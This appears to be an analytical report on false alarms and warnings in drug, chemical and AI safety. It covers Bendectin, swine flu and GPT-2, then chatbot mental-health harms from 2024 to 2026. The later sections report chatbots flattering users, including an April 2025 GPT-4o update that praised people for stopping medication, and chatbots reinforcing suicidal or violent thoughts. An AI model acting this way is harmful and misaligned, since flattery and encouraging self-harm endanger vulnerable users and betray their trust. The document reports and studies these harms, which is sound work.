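Finally, researchers must be able to count the harm consistently. Heart attacks are easier to count than most harms, because doctors can check symptoms, blood tests and heart tracings against agreed criteria. Even so, the relative risk of a heart attack with Vioxx was 3.88 in trials where an outside committee reviewed cardiovascular events, and 0.79 in trials with no known outside review.

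## False alarms in drug, chemical and AI safety

The products described so far all did serious harm, and somebody had warned about most of them long before sales stopped. These cases can't show whether people should believe new warnings more readily, because a history of disasters leaves out false alarms. Anyone deciding what to do about a new warning needs to know what share of all past warnings were followed by harm.

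### Selection by outcome

Suppose scientists and doctors give 1,000 warnings, each about a different product, and 40 prove true. Ten more products that nobody warned about also turn out to be harmful. A historian who studies the 50 harmful products will find that there were warnings about 40 of them, or 80%. A regulator who dealt with all 1,000 warnings as they arrived would have found that 40 of them, or 4%, were true.

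The historian's figure would be 80% whether there had been 100 warnings or 100,000, so collecting more disasters does not help estimate the regulator's figure. This problem, selection by outcome, is separate from hindsight bias. It would remain even if the historian judged every case only on the evidence available at the time, because the harmless products would still be missing from the sample.

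Lists of influential warnings also lack a count of false alarms. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) covers events that activists used to press for new policies on nuclear power, CFCs and other technologies. Some of these events did little damage. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, caused too little harm to measure, yet no company began building a new American nuclear plant for decades. The list gives some idea of what leads governments to act, but not of how often warnings turn out to be false.

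### When a warning is worth acting on

Warnings can be worth acting on even if few of them prove correct. Under the Hand formula (*P* × *L* > *B*), a precaution is justified when the probability of harm (*P*) exceeds the cost of the precaution (*B*) divided by the loss (*L*).

If acting on each of the 1,000 warnings costs $1 million, acting on all of them costs $1 billion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage acting on the 40 true warnings would prevent.

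| Loss if a true warning is ignored | Lowest probability that justifies acting | Loss prevented by acting on all 1,000 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $400 million | $600 million worse off |
| $25 million | 4% | $1 billion | Break even |
| $100 million | 1% | $4 billion | $3 billion better off |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $40 billion | $39 billion better off |

If the potential loss is $100 million, the regulator should act on every warning, even though 24 out of 25 will be false alarms.

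This assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the loss must be twice as likely to justify acting. The US National Academies point out that a cautious policy also assumes that resources are plentiful and that removing one hazard will not create a significant new one.

The formula is also easy to abuse unless people have to give evidence for the size of the loss as well as its probability. If they can choose any figure for the loss, a one-in-a-billion chance that civilisation ends will justify almost any precaution, but a one-in-a-billion chance that the precaution itself ends civilisation will be a reason not to take it.

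Warnings can be studied before anyone decides whether a ban is needed. If a $100,000 study could reliably identify true warnings, studying all 1,000 and then acting on the 40 true ones would cost $140 million, compared with $1 billion for acting on all of them. But harm may occur during the study, which matters most if the harm is irreversible.

### Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), published in the second volume of *Late lessons*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner try to count the times regulators acted against hazards that did not exist. They call a case a regulatory false positive if a regulator suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Later evidence must also give "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

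Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They checked each one against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies, and sorted the cases into six categories. The numbers below are counts from their published list.

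| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Critics considered only one of several dangers | Nuclear power |
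| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk may increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both conditions hold | Saccharin |

The American response to swine flu was the most costly of the four false positives. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for the whole population.

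Officials suspended the programme in December, after vaccinating about 40 million people, because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic that the programme was meant to guard against did not occur.

The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Assuming that vaccination would have prevented the entire loss, that figure alone justified spending $135 million if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%. The final bill, including lawsuits, was roughly $224 million, which would raise the threshold to about 6%. The $3.9 billion includes the economic cost of about 33,000 deaths, and the final bill includes compensation for injuries blamed on the vaccine, but neither sum measures the suffering. Hansen and Tickner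 think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, and condemning it merely because the virus disappeared would be outcome bias.

One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested a middle course of making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The minutes show no real discussion of this, although the director of the Center for Disease Control apparently rejected the idea during a break because distribution would take too long. The objection was serious, since most of the vaccine in 1957 had reached people too late. But two studies soon suggested that the virus was mild, and an openly debated plan to stockpile the vaccine would have made it easier to respond to these findings.

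The other three cases were less dramatic:

- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not apply to humans.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses until the 1980s, by which time reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat.
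- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected this crop disease to return. The blight did return, but it did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

### Whether false positives are rare

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but their study does not show how often precautions prove unnecessary. It shows that critics of regulation have often chosen poor examples. Of the cases they cited as false alarms, 28 were real risks, including lung cancer from second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer.

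Four of the critics' 88 examples passed Hansen and Tickner's test. To find regulators' error rate, we would instead need a list of every suspected hazard they acted on, including those nobody wrote about. The false negatives in *Late lessons* are also hand-picked, so comparing the two lists does not tell us which mistake is more common.

The test also counts undecided cases against the critics. J. F. Cole's complaint about lead, that nobody can prove a substance completely harmless, applies here too. If all 32 undecided cases involved regulation and later proved harmless, there would be 36 false positives instead of four. That assumption is extreme, and some of the 32 will doubtless turn out to be real risks, but the range from four to 36 is very wide.

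Classifying the cases is another difficulty. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for labelling risks as real when nobody had demonstrated actual or potential harm. In some cases the evidence was only a statistical association or a deliberately cautious official assumption. The 2013 list counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, for example, although the FDA classes it as generally recognised as safe. The list also errs against regulation by treating the link between mad cow disease and its human form as undecided, though most scientists had accepted it by then. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

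False positives may also be harder to discover. A dangerous product that stays on sale injures people, and researchers may eventually count the injuries. Once a regulator bans a harmless product, nobody is exposed to it and there is less reason to study it. Saccharin and irradiation attracted much research after regulators acted, but other products may have disappeared without it.

### Counts that start with warnings

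A better method is to start with a list of past warnings and check which were right. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed, and judged the warnings about a generation later. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 were valid and 13 were not. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. All 31 controversies became famous, so the 58% share of valid warnings does not apply to warnings in general.

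Some lists of drug dangers begin earlier, when the dangers are only suspected. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 possible dangers that the FDA had identified from reports of side effects between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. Of 57 resolved cases from 2014 and 2015 with relevant research, only 17 had at least one published study that supported the FDA's action. The other 40 were not necessarily false alarms, because the agency may have had unpublished evidence. Changing a label also imposes little burden, so under the formula even a fairly small probability can justify it.

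Most published suspicions about drugs never get a proper test. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected side effects and found no study confirming any of them. Their earlier review of 63 case reports found that controlled studies had supported three, but researchers had not evaluated 52 in detail almost six years later. The share of true warnings could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if all 52 were wrong, to nearly 90%, if all 52 were right.

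European officials have confirmed many warnings about chemicals but have been slow to act on them. By the end of 2018, they had completed detailed evaluations of 94 substances selected because of concerns. According to the *Chemical Evaluation report* by the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, officials judged 46 of these substances unsafe as currently used, and authorities had not yet acted to control 34 of the 46.

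The proportion of true warnings thus depends on who is warning, what they are warning about, and how much checking has already been done. There is no general rate from medicines or chemicals that can be applied to a warning about AI.

### Bendectin

Hansen and Tickner's count also leaves out the well-known false alarm over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. They classify it as an unregulated alarm because its manufacturer, Merrell, withdrew the drug without an order from a regulator. Merrell had earlier tried to sell thalidomide in the United States.

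The FDA approved Bendectin in 1956, and at its peak up to a quarter of pregnant American women took it. *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes et al., 2014) describes how letters linking the drug to birth defects began to appear in medical journals in the late 1960s. After thalidomide and DES, people were ready to believe such reports. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the story, and law firms ran publicity campaigns claiming that the drug caused deformities.

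In September 1980 an FDA committee reviewed 13 studies of the drug's use in pregnancy. Eleven found no link with birth defects, and two suggested a weak link with heart defects and cleft palate. The committee unanimously concluded that the data as a whole did not show an association. It still recommended limiting the drug to women whose nausea had not responded to simpler measures.

By 1983 the company faced more than 300 lawsuits. Its insurance premiums had reached $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its total income from Bendectin. It stopped selling the drug on 9 June 1983 and blamed bad publicity and the burden of litigation, as the FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) records.

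The scientific case for withdrawal was known to be weak at the time, because the committee had said so three years earlier. Stopping sales still made financial sense for the company, which had to pay for lawyers and insurance whether or not the drug was dangerous. The loss of the drug hurt pregnant women, who had no say in the decision.

Later evidence supported the committee's conclusion. Two analyses that pooled earlier studies found no sign that Bendectin caused birth defects. The national rate of birth defects was the same in 1985–87 as in 1978–80, when use of the drug peaked, though this comparison could miss a small increase in a rare defect.

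Hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 in 1981–87. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that withdrawing the drug may have harmed women in this way. But the second period begins two years before the withdrawal, so part of the rise may have another cause, such as frightened women already avoiding the drug.

The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients in April 2013 under the name Diclegis. The Associated Press' *FDA Approves Return of Drug for Morning Sickness* (2013) described the old scare as a false alarm, and that still seems right for birth defects. A recent review, *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy*, finds a favourable safety record for the fetus but also notes a large Quebec study that linked the combination to more malformations.

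Until 1976 Bendectin also contained dicyclomine, a drug that relaxes the gut, and the safety of that version is less certain. Murphy, Cirillo and colleagues (2023), in *In utero exposure to antiemetic and risk of adult-onset colorectal cancer*, followed 18,751 children born in California between 1959 and 1967. Those whose mothers had taken Bendectin during pregnancy were about three times as likely as the others to develop bowel cancer as adults. Only 12 of the exposed children developed it, and nobody has yet confirmed the finding. If it is correct, the alarm about birth defects was false but a real cancer risk was missed, so it is safer to classify individual warnings than whole products.

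The MGH Center for Women's Mental Health notes that William McBride, who had recognised thalidomide's effects in Sydney, became a hired expert witness in the Bendectin dispute. In 1993 an Australian tribunal struck him off the medical register for falsifying data in experiments on a different drug. His being right about thalidomide must have made him seem unusually credible, but each new warning still needed its own evidence.

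### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2 is a disputed example of a false alarm in AI. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019. It could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI therefore published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

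Many people now remember OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 as a false alarm. The company had implied that the model was too dangerous to publish, then published it nine months later without any obvious ill effect. Some researchers complained at the time that OpenAI was seeking publicity and that outsiders could not check its claims. The delay may not have protected anyone, because in August 2019, before OpenAI published the full model, two recent computer science graduates released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

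The more favourable reading is that OpenAI took a modest precaution against an uncertain risk. It described the staged release as an experiment and used the time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. The drawback was that researchers who wanted the full model had to wait a few months. Under the formula, even a small chance of serious misuse could justify that delay, provided it would have reduced that chance.

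The first reading is mostly right about GPT-2 itself, but the second is fairer to the decision. The prediction was early, but it was not absurd. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its much more capable models, although none seemed to have gained a significantly larger audience as a result. Hansen and Tickner would not count GPT-2 as a false positive under either reading, because no regulator was involved.

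Applying the formula to one warning at a time also leaves out how false alarms can weaken later warnings. People who remember the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm may take the next one less seriously. A company can limit this by stating in advance what harm it fears, how likely it thinks that harm is and what evidence would change its mind. If it put the risk at 5%, it then has no reason to be embarrassed when the harm doesn't occur.

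### The argument that past technologies proved safe

Lists of past false alarms mislead in the opposite direction from disaster histories. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had feared the printing press and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in an essay the same year that fear of our own inventions goes back to the myth of Prometheus. The implication is that fears about AI are probably wrong as well.

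The objection is that this argument suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some test. The list includes writing, printing and trains because the fears about them now look foolish, and leaves out leaded petrol and thalidomide because the fears about those were correct. The examples therefore show only that people overestimated the dangers of technologies that turned out to be safe. Applying them to AI assumes that AI is safe, which is the point in dispute. In the invented example above, LeCun is choosing from the 960 false warnings and the historian of disasters from the 40 true ones.

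A more careful version of the argument is that most new technologies turn out to be reasonably safe, so we should start by assuming that AI will too. This is a legitimate reason to start with a low probability of serious harm, but a low probability may still justify action if the possible loss is large. Evidence about AI in particular should also count for more than an average across technologies as different as writing and refrigerators.

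Some technologies became safe because people acted on warnings. The fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe was wrong, but many passengers did die in crashes. In 1889, after a collision near Armagh killed 80 people, the British Parliament made automatic continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains. Existing laws may protect people from some of AI's dangers in the same way, but anyone who relies on this argument has to show which laws apply and that authorities enforce them.

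The railway had both foolish and sensible critics, so asking whether "fears about trains" were justified is not very useful. The same is true of AI, where warnings range from fake news to the loss of human control. Someone could instead list the specific warnings people made in a particular year and check each one later, as Mazur did for older technologies. They would have to make the list before knowing which warnings would later look silly, so that those weren't left out.

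## Chatbots and mental health harm, 2024 to 2026

Since 2023, families, doctors and journalists have linked AI chatbots to suicides, delusions and emotional dependence. Of the harms people attribute to AI, these most resemble drug injuries. A company sells one product to millions of people, some of them come to serious harm, and somebody has to work out whether the product caused it. We can therefore date the warnings and responses much as we did for thalidomide and Vioxx.

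### First warnings and first deaths

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He later recalled being surprised by how quickly it could produce delusions in normal people. Warnings became more specific after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, because the conversations feel so real.

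Two months later, Sharma and colleagues described a possible mechanism in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). People who rate a model's answers during training sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so training on their ratings can teach the model to flatter, a tendency known as sycophancy. Østergaard offered a hypothesis, and Sharma's team measured flattery but did not measure injuries.

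Newspapers had already reported one death by then, that of a Belgian father who killed himself early in 2023 after conversations in which a chatbot on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to chatbot characters.

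### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted conversations in which the updated model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated people on stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In an account published that week, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in the usual tests and in a small user trial. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

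OpenAI's three-day response would be very fast for a drug. The company could act that quickly because anyone could recognise the flattery in a single answer, and because it could replace the model for every user at once. These advantages help little with harm that builds up over months of conversation. After OpenAI withdrew that version, people were still talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which plaintiffs later called a defective product.

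### Adam Raine's death and OpenAI's response

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had isolated him from his family.

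OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. It introduced parental controls in September, and in October it updated its default model to respond better to signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal intent. By OpenAI's own grading, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%.

OpenAI also published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes the suicide figure as a share of interactions, but OpenAI counted users. These numbers depend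 on difficult judgements. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses were acceptable, they agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days because so many people protested. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when it said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could be several hundred thousand people. Withdrawing thalidomide did its users little harm, since they could take another sedative, but someone attached to a chatbot may suffer when it is removed. Lawyers for families suing Character.AI raised the same concern when that company restricted teenagers' access.

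### The lawsuits

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

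The settlement also covered families in Colorado, Texas and New York. The companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability in the court filings (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

Character.AI was in bankruptcy by October 2026. Illinois and 39 other states and territories warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's access (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Oregon challenged an auction, planned for 1 December, that would include conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users'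 Private Chats*, 2026).

The Raine case is still undecided. California's courts have grouped it with similar suits in a single San Francisco proceeding, under the order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, the suits' central allegation is that GPT-4o is a defective product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

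In July 2026 there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 in the San Francisco proceeding (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A federal judge has also allowed a separate case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, to go ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

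State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent findings of harm. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe without good grounds. A state could prove that without knowing how many people ChatGPT has injured, just as we can criticise Grünenthal for advertising thalidomide as harmless without settling whether it should have foreseen the birth defects.

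### State laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users. California passed a similar law in October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit. The California law requires companies to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

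Governors signed another 16 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Ten had special provisions for minors. Most proposals follow California's model and add a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Congress had passed no chatbot law by the end of July, although the House of Representatives had approved a bill with similar protections for children.

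We don't know whether these measures work. Fraser and colleagues point out that people usually know a chatbot isn't a real person even when they are emotionally involved with it, so reminding them may achieve little. A more forceful Californian proposal, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), would stop the conversation if a user twice expressed an intention to harm themselves or others within 72 hours, and would allow it to resume only after a staff member had reviewed the case.

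The table gives response lags for the main problems. It omits recognition lags because experts do not yet generally accept that chatbots cause suicide or psychosis.

| Problem | First credible warning | Action | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: open-ended chats with minors | October 2024 (Garcia) | October 2025, ban announced | 12 months |
| ChatGPT: delusions | August 2023 (Østergaard) | October 2025, model update | 26 months |
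| ChatGPT: suicidal teenagers | October 2024 (Garcia) | September 2025, parental controls | 11 months |
| GPT-4o: flattering update | April 2025 (users' complaints) | 28 April 2025, withdrawal begins | 3 days |
| Companion chatbots: state law | October 2024 (Garcia) | November 2025, New York law in force | 13 months |

Garcia's suit concerned another company's product, so one could reasonably measure OpenAI's lag on suicidal teenagers from the Raine suit instead, which would reduce it to a month. Østergaard's 2023 article was a hypothesis, and a stricter measure would start from clinical cases. Even measured from the earlier dates, these lags are closer to the 19 months for thalidomide's nerve damage than to the 51 years for leaded petrol.

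### What is established and what is alleged

Several facts do not depend on the outcome of any trial. Some people had long and intimate conversations with chatbots shortly before they died. OpenAI released an overly flattering model and has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Chatbots have sometimes responded dangerously to people in crisis.

A 2026 study described by JCOTS examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that prolonged chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in almost 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. These percentages do not apply to ordinary users because the study included only people who had reported severe harm.

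The claims that a chatbot caused any particular death, and that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous and rushed it out anyway, are still only allegations. One of the most recent cases shows why causation is difficult to judge. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, painted a picture before his death and wrote on the back that "the flourishing mind" suffers among people. His father told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, had come up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

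This suggests that the conversations had influenced how he thought about his life, but it cannot show whether he would have lived without them. Fischhoff's findings also apply here, since readers who know the outcome will notice the ominous passages in a transcript more than the ordinary ones.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate of harm

Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of these people would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it about their despair.

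The harm done by ChatGPT is the difference between the number of people who die and the number who would have died without it. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about 720. We could not tell which was happening from case reports, however many we had.

Doctors needed only a few cases to identify the injuries from thalidomide and DES because those injuries were otherwise rare. Heart attacks are common, so it took randomised trials to show that Vioxx caused them. Suicide and psychosis are also common, which makes it hard to tell from individual cases whether a chatbot was the cause. The case reports about chatbots could also resemble those about Bendectin, a drug so widely used that it attracted hundreds of lawsuits over birth defects it had not caused. The growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI is therefore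 weak evidence of how often ChatGPT causes harm.

OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis have the same limitation. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are suicidal.

To measure a chatbot's effect on its users, researchers need to compare them with people of similar age, mental health and circumstances who used no chatbot or a less flattering one. Without that matching, the comparison could mislead, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Studies of DES faced the same problem, because doctors prescribed it to women whose pregnancies were already in trouble.

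A case-control study like the one Herbst's team did on DES could help. Researchers would compare the chat histories of people who had a crisis with those of similar people who did not. These histories would be more reliable than a mother's memory of a drug she took 20 years earlier, but the companies hold them. Fraser and colleagues also note that coroners and clinicians rarely record whether a person had been talking to a chatbot.

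Case reports can still justify action. Anyone with the transcript can read a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, whereas doctors could not watch thalidomide damaging an embryo. If the reply encourages self-harm, the company has reason to correct the fault without waiting for a population study.

### What experiments show about cause and effect

The clearest experimental results so far concern flattery. Cheng and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more certain they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted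 the model more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their models sycophantic.

Another recent experiment, which JCOTS describes, assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Afterwards, those who received uncritical affirmation found it more of an effort to deal with other people and were less satisfied with their social lives. These studies are good evidence that flattery changes attitudes, at least for a short time, but they did not measure suicide or psychosis.

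Experiments on longer use have produced less alarming or more mixed results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks after randomly assigning them to different forms of ChatGPT and topics of conversation. Discussing personal matters left people slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended conversation did. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness could have caused their heavy use as well as resulted from it. Some benefits may also fade. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots designed to treat mental illness in which symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

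*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) shows that researchers can test a gradual effect over a longer period. In an experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

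This result gives us reason to doubt that small influences must add up to large ones over many conversations. We can learn little about delusions from it, because Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against people's beliefs, whereas a sycophantic chatbot reinforces them. Researchers could still adapt the design by randomly assigning users to existing or stronger safeguards, though they could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to be harmful.

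The main obstacle for rare outcomes is size. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the risks in the two groups. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 a year. To detect a 50% increase, to 21 per 100,000, a researcher would have to follow about 560,000 people in each group for a year. No university could easily do this, but that many people is only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

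### A public health problem or a familiar panic

Some writers think governments should treat chatbots as a public health problem without waiting for trials of this kind. Fraser and colleagues call the reported deaths "sentinel events", a medical term for serious incidents that should prompt an investigation even if nobody knows how common they are. They recommend a general duty of care, which would make companies responsible for protecting users from dangers that no specific rule covers. Others want drug-style approval before release. JCOTS also favours legislation now. It argues from the history of social media that companies' voluntary promises have mostly failed and that companies have withheld data researchers need.

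The comparison with thalidomide partly supports this side. Companies released chatbots to teenagers without testing how months of intimate conversation would affect them. Doctors and families noticed problems one at a time, with no system for collecting their reports. But thalidomide caused a distinctive injury that largely disappeared after the drug was withdrawn. Nobody has shown a similar fall in suicides or psychosis since GPT-4o's retirement, and one would be hard to detect.

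The opposing view is that adults have repeatedly panicked about children and new media. The psychologist Amy Orben describes this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She cites a 1941 study in which a paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Each new technology revives the same worries, and researchers start again before they have settled the questions about the last one.

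Evidence on social media gives this view some support. Orben reviewed more than 80 reviews and studies of digital technology and teenagers' well-being, and found only a small negative correlation, mostly in weak research. Chatbots may also help some teenagers. In a survey by the charity Common Sense Media, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with the chatbot.

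Yet Orben and her colleagues advised the British government that the extreme harm some children had suffered from social media warranted a response. This is consistent with the research on panics, which mostly concerns average effects. The average effect can be close to zero even if a small number of people are severely harmed.

The choice of precaution therefore matters more than whether "panic" is the right word. Training a chatbot not to encourage self-harm is a small burden and takes nothing valuable from other users, so the Hand formula supports it even if the risk is small. Banning teenagers from using chatbots would be a larger burden, because some would lose a source of help, so it would need stronger evidence.

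### An epidemiology of AI

Epidemiologists study how disease is distributed in populations and have often identified a cause before anyone understood how it worked. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a similar approach to AI. It cites John Snow's work on cholera and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's studies linking smoking to lung cancer, which came decades before scientists understood the molecular mechanism.

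His proposal covers professionals who consult AI at work. Software would record eight things about each consultation:

- the question, the AI's recommendation and its reasons
- how serious a mistake would be
- how well the recommendation follows the relevant policy
- how well the evidence supports the reasons
- whether the professional overrode the recommendation, and what replaced it

Suppose a bank employee asks an AI whether to approve a mortgage, and it recommends rejection because the applicant started their job recently. The recommendation might comply with the bank's policy but get a low score for evidence, because length of employment predicts default poorly after accounting for income stability. The low score would prompt the employee to check the recommendation. Over thousands of cases, the bank could see where the AI tended to go wrong, and researchers could eventually test whether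 low scores predicted bad outcomes.

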